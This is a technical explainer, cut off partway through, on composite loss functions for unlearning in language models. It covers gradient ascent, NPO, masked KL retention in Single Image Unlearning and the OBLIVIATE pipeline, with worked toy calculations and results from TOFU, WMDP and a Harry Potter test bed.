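# Unlearning losses that combine masking, teacher distillation and factual anchoring in language models

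## What unlearning is and why its loss has several terms

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from an already trained model. The surest way is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. For a large language model, that takes roughly as much computation as the first training run, so most researchers look for ways to edit the existing weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with less computation. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180 papers on the subject published since 2021. The usual method is a short extra round of training on a purpose-built loss, the quantity that training minimizes. That loss is usually a sum of one term that suppresses the unwanted material and others that preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

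Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIATE*, list copyright, privacy and harmful outputs as the reasons for unlearning. Developers have trained models on books and newspapers without permission, and some of the owners have sued. Models can also repeat personal details, and European data protection law lets people demand deletion of theirs. On harmful outputs, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge available to anyone who gets past the refusal, whereas unlearning removes it. These motives call for somewhat different results. Someone who invokes a deletion right wants a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on their data. For bioweapons, the aim is to remove the capability itself, even if a model retrained without the dangerous texts would have learned it from others.

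### Prediction, and where the training data ends up

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $h$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{h_j}}{\sum_k e^{h_k}}$$

Suppose a model with a toy vocabulary of three tokens is given the prompt "The capital of France is". Logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "old" give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

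Training runs the model over a text and charges it, at each position, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}(X;\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log P(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. If "Paris" comes next in the toy case, the loss is −ln 0.665, about 0.41. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this for many more batches of text. Each step changes many weights at once, later texts change the same weights again, and the algorithm keeps no record of how much each text changed each weight.

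Deleting a document from the training files after training does not change the model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that the document's information stays in the learned parameters, and that an outsider who can only query the model can often recover some of it by membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data. This information is probably spread unevenly across the parameters. Qiu and colleagues describe a family of methods that find the weights most closely tied to a piece of knowledge and update only those. But the weights that carry one fact tend to carry others as well. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tried four baseline methods and found it hard to unlearn the chosen material without hurting performance on closely related material.

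### The retrained reference and the (ε, δ) definition

The forget set, written $D_f$, holds the texts or question-answer pairs whose influence the developer wants to remove. The literature uses "retain set" in two ways. In formal definitions, it is everything else in the training data, $D \setminus D_f$. For a commercial language model, outsiders do not have that corpus, and running all of it through an unlearning procedure would be impractical even for the developer. In practice, and from here on, the retain set is a much smaller collection of texts that the developer uses during unlearning to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. One benchmark used in Klochkov (2025), *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, takes the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki as the retain set. Klochkov replaces the wiki articles with a larger,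 general sample of web text that he can reuse for later unlearning requests.

Unlearning is judged against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Two training runs on identical data still end in slightly different weights, because initialization and batch order are random. The comparison must therefore be between the distribution of models that unlearning produces and the distribution that retraining produces, rather than between an unlearned model and one particular retrained model.

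Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, write this down as follows. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training algorithm and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning algorithm, which takes in the trained model, the forget set and the data. Then $\mathcal{U}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f, D) \in R] + \delta$$

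and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words: pick any property a model might have. The chance that an unlearned model has it may exceed the chance that a retrained model has it by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a margin $\delta$, and the other way round.

Suppose a membership test wrongly flags the deleted text as training data in 5 per cent of retrained models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the test can flag it in at most 0.05 × 1.105 + 0.01, or about 6.5 per cent, of unlearned models, so an attacker learns almost nothing. With ε = 3, the factor of 1.105 rises to about 20, and the two inequalities together allow a flag rate of up to 95 per cent, so a moderate ε guarantees very little.

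The definition applies to a procedure over many runs, so a single finished model cannot satisfy or violate it. Triantafillou and colleagues define it for one fixed dataset and forget set, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a stronger version that requires the guarantee for every possible forget set.

When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. The only known way to achieve this for neural networks is to retrain, at least in part. A developer can split the data into shards, train a separate component on each, and on request retrain only the components whose shards contain the deleted texts. But this takes as much compute as retraining from scratch if the forget set has texts in every shard, and it works only if the developer sharded the data before training. All other methods are approximate. They need far less compute, but their ε and δ are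 generally unknown, including when they use composite losses.

### The general form of a composite loss

Since nobody can afford the retrained reference, a loss for a real language model cannot measure distance from it. It has to make do with two things that a developer can compute:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(D_f;\theta) + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(D_r;\theta)$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ is high while the model still predicts the forget set well, and falls as it stops doing so. The simplest version is the training loss with its sign flipped, averaged over the forget set. Minimising it, which is known as gradient ascent, drives the probability of each true next token towards zero. This term does not protect the model's other abilities. Most tokens in a Harry Potter novel are ordinary English, so a model can greatly lower the term by losing its ability to predict English. The term also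 has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, and a model trained on it alone can collapse.

The retention term, $L_{\text{retain}}$, penalises changes to behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Klochkov gives two common forms. The first is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The second compares the model's whole output distribution with the starting model's on the same texts, so it penalises any drift, even towards greater accuracy. Klochkov reports that experiments often favour the second.

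In the second form, the retention term is at its minimum at the first step because the model is still identical to the starting model. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the forget term alone determines the first update. The retention term takes effect only once the model has changed, so it limits damage without preventing it.

The weight λ sets how much retention counts relative to suppression. At zero, only the suppression term remains, and if λ is very large, the model hardly changes. A loss can have several retention terms, each with its own weight and texts; Xu and colleagues' OBLIVIATE loss has two.

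### Comparing two predictions

A retention term of the second form needs a measure of how far one prediction is from another. The teacher is the model that supplies the prediction to match, the student is the model being changed, and training the student to match the teacher is called distillation. In the toy example, suppose an unlearning step aimed at something else has lowered the logit of "Paris" from 2 to 1.

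| | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, $p$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's logits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Student's probabilities, $q$ | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |

Cross-entropy is the training loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the single correct token:

$$\text{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_j p_j \log q_j = 0.952$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs the gap between the two log-probabilities by the teacher's probability:

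$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j} = 0.120$$

Unlearning losses often compute mean squared error on logits rather than probabilities. Here only one of the three logits differs, by 1, so the error is 1/3.

The first two are closer relatives than the numbers suggest. Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula gives

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log p_j - \sum_j p_j \log q_j = \text{CE}(p,q) - H(p)$$

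where $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how undecided the teacher is. In the example it is 0.832, and 0.120 + 0.832 = 0.952. If the teacher is fixed, $H(p)$ does not depend on the student's weights, so cross-entropy and KL divergence have the same gradients and train the student identically. They differ only as readings. A perfect copy of the teacher scores 0 on KL divergence but 0.832 on cross-entropy, so a cross-entropy value on its own does not show how well the student matches.

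This holds only when the fixed distribution supplies the weights. Klochkov's retention term puts the student's distribution first, so the leftover entropy is the student's and changes during training. In the toy example, the two orders give similar values (0.123 and 0.120). The order matters a great deal when one model gives almost no probability to a token that the other favours, which is the situation a forgetting term is designed to create.

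Mean squared error on logits can penalize a student whose predictions match the teacher's exactly. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so if each student logit is 1 higher than the teacher's, the KL divergence is 0 but the mean squared error is 1. Mean squared error also counts a given logit gap equally for every token in the vocabulary, including the thousands with very little teacher probability, whereas KL divergence and cross-entropy depend mostly on the tokens to which the teacher gives substantial probability.

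### Test beds and scores

Papers on composite losses often use the same few tests, including one whose forget set is the seven Harry Potter novels. Xu and colleagues split the novels into 500 documents, then asked the model two-option and four-option questions about them, on which guessing scores 50 and 25 per cent respectively. The test's realism also makes it messy, because there is no reference model retrained without the novels, and much of their content also appears in reviews and fan pages outside the forget set.

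TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, gives up realism for control. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then asks an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent. Because the authors exist nowhere else, fine-tuning a second copy on the remaining pairs yields a cheap approximation to the retrained reference. The score rests on the truth ratio, computed for each question in the forget set:

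$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased correct answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A model that has learned the fact should give a ratio well below 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from one distribution, then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of that test, so high is good, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. That is a lenient reading, since a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the smallest forget set offers just 40 questions in which to find one.

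WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *TULIP* (2026) gives the total as 3,668, though one version of the paper by Li and colleagues has 4,157. To avoid publishing a manual, Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning aims to lower a model's accuracy towards 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low score *likely* lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

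Results on all of these tests come as three kinds of score: forget quality, utility and fluency. Forget quality, in the broad sense, is any measure of how completely the model has lost the forget set, from question accuracy to membership inference, and includes TOFU's p-value. Utility measures what the model retains. For the Harry Potter and WMDP tests, this is usually accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. TOFU has its own composite score, which covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. Fluency measures whether the output still reads as language. Xu and colleagues have GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 5 and average five ratings. They instruct it to ignore factual accuracy, so a fluent but false answer about Hogwarts can score 5.

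## Early composite losses and the conflict between their terms

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, proposed one of the first composite losses for language models. It is meant for developers who have collected bad answers, for instance from user reports, but cannot pay people to write good ones. The goal is therefore looser than matching the retrained reference. The model's output on a forget-set prompt should differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer, and even blank space or gibberish counts as success.

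### The three terms of the 2023 loss

Let $\mathcal{L}(y \mid x;\theta)$ be the training loss summed over the tokens of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The prompt's own tokens do not count, because Yao and colleagues found that unlearning worked much better when they left them out. The three terms are

$$L_{\text{fgt}} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} \mathcal{L}(y \mid x;\theta)$$

$$L_{\text{rdn}} = \sum_{x\in D_f} \frac{1}{|Y_{\text{rdn}}|}\sum_{y'\in Y_{\text{rdn}}} \mathcal{L}(y' \mid x;\theta)$$

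$$L_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\sum_{i} \text{KL}\big(p^{\,o}_i \,\|\, p_i\big)$$

and each training step descends on all of them at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

$L_{\text{fgt}}$ applies gradient ascent to the unwanted answers. $L_{\text{rdn}}$ trains the model to respond to the same prompts with answers from $Y_{\text{rdn}}$, a pool of replies to unrelated questions. Yao and colleagues reason that a model can stop giving an answer either by losing that answer or by losing the ability to write coherent text. The random replies are at least grammatical, so training on them pushes the model towards losing only the answer.

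$L_{\text{nor}}$ is the retention term. At each answer position $i$ in ordinary question-answer pairs, it compares the current model's distribution $p_i$ with the distribution $p^{\,o}_i$ of the original model, which acts as the teacher. Yao and colleagues first tried ordinary training on the retain set, but it did not preserve performance well. They also found that the retain set needs the same format as the forget set. If one contains questions and answers and the other contains book text, the model can learn to decide from the format alone whether to produce nonsense, and it keeps the unwanted knowledge.

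### Why gradient ascent collapses

Yao and colleagues expected large language models to tolerate gradient ascent better than small classifiers do, because they have so much more capacity. When they ran it on its own, the model fell apart. The reason is visible in the derivative of the ascent term with respect to the target token's logit:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{target}}}{\partial h_{\text{target}}} = 1 - p_{\text{target}}$$

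In the earlier toy example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.665, so gradient ascent pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.335. When the probability has dropped to 0.01, the strength is 0.99. Ordinary training has the same factor, so it slows down as the correct token approaches certainty. Gradient ascent instead pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped predicting, and it has no stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* shows that in a simple linear classifier, the weights diverge linearly because each step on an already forgotten example changes them by a roughly constant amount.

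Yao and colleagues ran pure gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, with harmful questions and answers as the forget set. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had passed 60, yet the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with whitespace or strings of junk, but it also failed on ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the heading "Answer:" over and over. A high loss on the forget set therefore did not show that the model had stopped giving harmful answers, and Yao and colleagues advise continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply.

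The same thing happens on TOFU. When *Negative Preference Optimization* used gradient ascent alone to remove 5 per cent of the invented authors, utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. This makes sense because TOFU measures how closely the model resembles one that never read about those authors, and such a model would not output gibberish about them.

### What the full loss achieved in 2023

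The main experiment used harmful questions and answers as the forget set and TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, as the retain set. Yao and colleagues sent each model 200 harmful prompts that it had not seen during unlearning, and a moderation model flagged the harmful replies. Diversity is the share of unique tokens in the output, so a reply that repeats one character scores near zero. Both versions of the loss below include the KL term, although the paper calls the one without random answers just "gradient ascent".

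| Model | Original: harmful replies / diversity | Ascent + KL | Ascent + KL + random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% / 0.804 | 3% / 0.101 | 7% / 0.818 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% / 0.809 | 4% / 0.271 | 4% / 0.218 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% / 0.358 | 1% / 0.955 | 3% / 0.167 |

Harmful replies nearly vanished, including on new prompts. The random-answer term restored varied text only in the smallest model. On ordinary questions, it raised the scores given by a model that rates answer quality. Llama 2's score rose from −4.25 to −3.44, compared with −3.34 before unlearning. But Llama 2's answers also became less similar to the original model's, so the random-answer term did not help the KL term in every respect.

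In the copyright experiment, they fine-tuned the models on the first Harry Potter book, then tried to remove it. Llama 2 leaked text on 81 per cent of extraction attempts before unlearning and on 0 or 1 per cent afterwards, mostly because it repeated a single character. When the forget set consisted of false answers to factual questions, the rate of false answers on similar new questions fell from 45.5 to 8.5 per cent, again with almost no variety in the output. On OPT-1.3B, the method took about 2 per cent of the computing time of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model towards preferred answers. Harmful replies were about as rare with both methods (3 to 7 per cent with unlearning, 7.5 per cent with reinforcement learning).

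These are small models from 2022 and 2023, and the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The loss weights are more informative. Across models and tasks, Yao and colleagues set the weight on the ascent term anywhere from 0.05 to 2, a forty-fold range, while the KL weight stayed at 0.5 or 1. The loss does not determine the right balance between the terms, so one has to search for it again for each new model or task.

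### Bounding the forgetting term

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, replaces the ascent term and leaves the rest of the composite loss alone. It starts from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats every forget-set answer as a rejected one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

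The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets the answer. The added 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a floor of zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound, which holds for any finite β, with the method's stability. Differentiating shows what happens to each example:

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

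The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight. With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely, so examples the model has already forgotten contribute little to the update. As β approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 for longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent. The model's parameters still drift under NPO, because the loss reaches its minimum only when the answer's probability is zero, but *Negative Preference Optimization* proves that in its simplified setting the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower.

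In 2024, NPO with a retention loss became the first method to give reasonable results on TOFU when a model had to forget half of the data. Earlier methods already struggled with a tenth. NPO also did better than gradient ascent in a later test by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), who ran several methods on Llama-2-7B with 5 per cent of TOFU to forget in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*. Gradient ascent ended with a forget quality of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, almost no forgetting by that measure, and a utility of 0.558. Adding a retention loss to it raised forget quality to 0.04 but lowered utility to 0.358. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.63 and a utility of 0.592, compared with a utility of 0.628 for the model before unlearning.

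Zhai and colleagues still object to NPO because they think it shares a flaw with gradient ascent. Both are versions of negated cross-entropy, the training loss with its sign flipped. Such a loss lowers one token's probability without controlling where that probability goes. It may move to a synonym, and the model can end up more certain than before. In the toy example, lowering the logit of "Paris" from 2 to −3 reduces its probability to 0.013, raises that of "Lyon" from 0.245 to 0.721, and reduces the entropy of the prediction from 0.832 to 0.645. The model is now fairly confident of a wrong answer, unlike a model that never learned the fact. Zhai and colleagues instead flatten the 5,000 highest logits towards a common value. When they flattened only the top logit, utility dropped to about 0.0001, which they attribute to probability moving to synonyms.

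The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) argues that gradient ascent is not the inverse of training. It cites a proof that, in overparameterised networks, ascent raises the loss on the forget set but leaves the internal representations largely intact. Instead of starting with ascent, *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) trains a copy of the model to memorise the forget set even better while keeping its predictions on the retain set steady, then moves the original weights away from that copy. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) still uses gradient ascent but limits its instability with a smaller step size for the forget set than for the retain set.

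Bounded forgetting terms also have a drawback, which Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. They used the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest rival, at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. Across 14 unlearning methods and three model sizes, this gap stayed above that of the retrained reference in 41 of 42 cases, and the one exception had severely damaged the model's general utility. For losses like NPO, they explain that the forgetting gradient fades once a token becomes unlikely but the retention gradient does not, so the retention term determines where training stops. Longer training with the same loss does not help. Their theorem assumes that the retention term keeps the correct tokens above some minimum level, but in 34 of the 42 cases they could confirm the result directly from measured probabilities.

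### When retention undoes forgetting

Why should a retention term hold up the forget set at all, when its texts are different ones? The two sets share a model, and often a good deal of wording. On TOFU, Yin and colleagues found that about 44 per cent of the word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain ones. Let $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ be the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets. A small descent step of size $\eta$ on the retain set changes the forget-set loss by approximately

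$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_f \approx -\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_f \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_r$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, the retention step makes the model better at predicting the forget set, which works against unlearning; if it is negative, the step helps forgetting. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses this quantity to measure how hard a forgetting task is, since it also governs the minimum loss of retain utility for a given amount of forgetting. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a related result for individual directions in a weight matrix, showing that where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly, any update along that direction that improves one objective worsens the other. *CURE* (2026) tracked the gradients of an existing unlearning method on a film recommender built on Llama-2 7B and found that the update direction switched back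 and forth between the two objectives early in training.

A KL term can contradict the unlearning goal more directly, within a single prediction. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind WMDP, point out in *Single Image Unlearning* that the KL term trains the model to copy the original model's whole distribution, including the name the developer wants removed. They studied models that read both images and text, and aimed to make them stop recognising a person or character in pictures while keeping their general knowledge about that person or character.

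### Single Image Unlearning and its two masks

Single Image Unlearning (SIU) trains on one image of the target. The running example pairs an image of Donald Trump with a question and the answer "The person is Jacob Campbell". Li and colleagues chose a false name over "I don't know" after testing LLaVA, an open image-and-text model, on private photographs of 190 people who could not have been in its training data. LLaVA never answered that it didn't know. It guessed common names or answered "a man". A false name is thus closer to what a model without the knowledge would produce than "I don't know" is.

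When the model was trained only on a false name, it recognised the man as both Trump and Campbell. Further training examples therefore give Trump a new, invented appearance, restate the true fact that he is a politician and former president, and restate facts about other people.

The loss has two parts, and training descends on both, so it contains no ascent term:

$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{CE}} + 0.75\,L_{\text{DMK}}$$

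$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss on these sentences. $L_{\text{DMK}}$, the Dual Masked KL loss, is a KL term with the original model as teacher and two kinds of switch. Written out over positions $t$ and vocabulary entries $v$, with $p$ for the original model and $q$ for the student, it is

$$L_{\text{DMK}} = \sum_t m_t \sum_v k_v\, p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The token-level mask $m_t$ is 0 at positions where the training sentence contradicts what the original model learned, such as those of "Jacob" and "Campbell", and 1 elsewhere. The vocabulary-level mask $k_v$ is 0 for the tokens of the target's name and 1 for all others.

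The probabilities that Li and colleagues report for the original LLaVA illustrate why they use both masks. Asked who is in a picture of Trump, the model begins its answer with "The picture features" and then gives "President" a probability of 0.42, "Donald" 0.22 and "Trump" 0.02. Suppose the student has already cut "Donald" to 0.01. The gradient of a plain KL retention term on a student logit is $q - p$, the student's probability minus the original model's, which here is 0.01 − 0.22 = −0.21. Gradient descent on this term therefore raises the logit of "Donald" again, reversing the reduction made by the other term.

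With the vocabulary mask on, "Donald" and "Trump" drop out of the sum, and the remaining weights add up to 0.76. The gradient on the logit of "Donald" becomes 0.76 × 0.01, which is slightly positive, so descent now lowers that logit. The masked sum is lowest when the student gives the name no probability and scales up everything else in proportion, with "President" at 0.42 / 0.76 = 0.55. The sum is then 0.76 × ln 0.76, or −0.21, compared with 0 for an unchanged copy of the original model. A masked KL term therefore serves both retention and forgetting, which is why Xu and colleagues can build OBLIVIATE's suppression on vocabulary masking alone.

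One position later, after "President", the original model gives "Donald" 0.68 and "Trump" 0.31. Removing both leaves only 0.01 for the rest of the vocabulary. Li and colleagues argue that copying such tiny values would teach the student to avoid every other word too, reducing its general ability. By the formula above, the pull at this position would be weak because the remaining weights are so small, but it would still be towards the original model's remaining probabilities, scaled up a hundredfold. The token mask skips such positions, leaving the cross-entropy loss to teach "Jacob Campbell" there.

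### The tests on LLaVA

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, MMUBench. They started with 300 concepts, collected at least 50 images of each and kept the 20 concepts that LLaVA recognised, including public figures, cartoon characters and painting styles. They used one image per concept for training and the rest for testing. Training took six steps.

The table gives their results for Trump on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaVA. "Forgotten" is the share of test questions on which the model no longer identified him. "Other abilities" is the average score on eight public image-and-text benchmarks. Perplexity measures how unnatural the output reads, so lower is better.

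| Method | Forgotten, 7B / 13B | Other abilities, 7B / 13B | Perplexity, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer "I do not know" | 58.3 / 10.7 | 58.3 / 63.4 | 75.1 / 60.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3 / 24.7 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 373.6 / 144.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 33.0 / 17.3 | 60.0 / 63.2 | 198.1 / 114.1 |
| SIU | 99.0 / 90.0 | 60.7 / 63.4 | 61.2 / 54.3 |

With the KL term, the 7B model kept the abilities that it lost under gradient ascent alone. On both models, forgetting was weaker with the KL term than without it, and on the 13B model the difference was well outside the spread between runs. This fits Li and colleagues' diagnosis, as do the model's answers after ascent plus KL. It avoided Trump's name, but when asked which branch of the military the man in the picture had established in 2019, it answered the Space Force. It answered 38 per cent of such indirect questions correctly,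 against 16 per cent for SIU.

SIU also scored between 91 and 100 on nine other concepts. Removing all 20 concepts at once with either ascent method left LLaVA repeating the word "image", while SIU still scored 97.

Without the token mask, SIU's score on the 7B model falls from 99.0 to 92.0. Without the vocabulary mask, it falls to 94.3. The masks help, but both drops are small compared with SIU's lead over ascent plus KL, which scored 33.0. Most of that lead must therefore come from elsewhere, probably from the false name and the rest of the training data. Li and colleagues did not test SIU with both masks removed, which would show how strongly a plain KL term restores the name. Any harm from the vocabulary mask is hard to detect. On MM-Vet, one of the eight benchmarks, the model scored 28.9 with the mask and 29.4 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

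### Whether the masks remove the conflict

The masks remove the direct contradiction, because the KL term no longer raises the name's probability at a masked entry or position. But this works only for tokens that someone has listed. In the worked example, the vocabulary mask raises the probability of "President" from 0.42 to 0.55, so the retention term makes the model *more* likely to describe the photograph as showing a president. That is a leak when the request is to stop recognising the face, but adding "President" to the list would begin to damage the general knowledge that SIU tries to keep. Nicknames, job titles and spellings in other languages cause the same problem.

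The masks also don't prevent updates to shared weights from affecting other outputs. After SIU, LLaVA misnamed both Trump and his wife in a family photograph, calling her "Emily". When Li and colleagues cropped the picture to show her alone, the model recognised Melania Trump and could name her husband. They call the misnaming a positive butterfly effect because they think the model had inferred her identity from his. If the goal is to remove only Trump's face, however, the misnaming is an unwanted side effect.

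Masking therefore mostly moves the conflict from individual predictions to the choice of tokens to mask and the weights that forgotten and retained knowledge share. In a similar 2026 loss from Zhai and colleagues, a separate language model marks the sensitive spans in each answer. The loss flattens the predictions for the first three tokens of each span, ignores the rest of the span and applies the KL term only to the ordinary words around it. The boundary between what to forget and what to keep then depends on how well the separate model marks the spans. Other methods train towards a single target distribution instead of balancing opposed terms.

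## OBLIVIATE: the three-term loss step by step

OBLIVIATE takes the SIU mask that removes chosen names from the vocabulary and applies it to whole books. SIU's other mask, which is token-level, would require someone to mark the target words in every sentence of the forget set, and Xu and colleagues consider this too expensive for long texts. They add two more loss terms to limit the damage and use GPT-4o to prepare much of the training material.

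*Obliviate: Efficient Unmemorization for Protecting Intellectual Property in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a separate method with almost the same name, designed to stop a model from reciting memorised passages. The method suppresses tokens at regular intervals through a passage and applies a KL term to the tokens in between.

### Listing the target tokens

The target tokens are the words or word pieces whose probability the masked loss suppresses. SIU needed only one person's name, but seven novels contain hundreds of characters, places, objects and events, too many to list by hand. Xu and colleagues considered two automatic alternatives. Token frequency statistics are quick to compute but tend to miss unique names. Named entity recognition, which tags people and places in text, depends on a predefined set of targets.

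OBLIVIATE prompts GPT-4o with a starting list of tokens ("Harry", "Ron", "Hermione", "Hogsmeade", "Sirius" and so on) and asks for tokens in the supplied documents that have similar contexts, meanings or patterns. It repeats the prompt and pools the answers to extend the list. For the 400 WMDP documents, this step took about 26 seconds, compared with 991 seconds for the whole unlearning process.

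Xu and colleagues concede that GPT-4o may miss expressions that are sensitive only in context, and that relying on it makes the list unstable. Another problem is that GPT-4o returns words, but the mask acts on vocabulary entries. Llama 2, the model in the Harry Potter experiment, has only 32,000 entries, so it splits many rare names into several pieces, some of which also appear in ordinary words. Masking every piece of a name would suppress parts of unrelated words, while masking only the first piece might suppress something as common as "Her". Xu and colleagues don't explain which they do.

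### Building the retain texts

The pipeline then assembles three collections, each as large as the forget set. Each collection has 500 documents for Harry Potter and 400 for WMDP, of which 350 cover biology and 50 cybersecurity. For TOFU, each has 40, 200 or 400 documents, because each question-answer pair counts as one document.

*Generic documents* should resemble the forget set in meaning and length without containing its content. For each chunk of Harry Potter, Xu and colleagues ask GPT-4o for four similar novels of about the same number of words, with none of the same characters, places or events. They keep the candidate with the highest BM25 score against the original chunk. BM25 is a formula that search engines use to rank documents by the words they share with a query. In its usual form, for a candidate $g$ and an original document $d$, it is

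$$\text{BM25}(g,d)=\sum_{w\in d}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,g)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,g)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|g|}{\bar{\ell}}\right)}$$

where $f(w,g)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the candidate, $|g|$ is the candidate's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. IDF is large for words that few documents contain. The fraction makes repetition count for less and less. With $k_1$ = 1.5 and documents of average length, a word that occurs ten times adds only about 2.2 times as much as a word that occurs once.

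BM25 gives higher scores to documents that share rare words, and the rarest words in a Harry Potter chapter are the names that the generic document must not contain. If GPT-4o leaves "Hogwarts" in one of its four candidates, that candidate's score goes up. The only safeguard Xu and colleagues describe against this is the prompt. A developer who already has a suitable retain set can skip this step.

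*Other-style documents* cover the same broad domain in a different style. For the novels, these are books from other genres, such as historical or contemporary fiction. For forget sets that are not stories, Xu and colleagues consider shuffling the tokens of the generic documents sufficient. This is a strange choice for material meant to preserve fluency, since shuffling keeps the word frequencies but destroys the grammar.

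*World-fact documents* come from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Xu and colleagues introduce them as a supplement for forget sets that touch on general knowledge such as geography or cuisine, but the final loss includes a WikiText term with the same weight for every dataset.

### Training with low-rank adapters

OBLIVIATE does not change the model's weights directly. It uses low-rank adapters, or LoRA, which keep each large weight matrix $W$ frozen and add the product of two thin trainable matrices to it:

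$$W' = W + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

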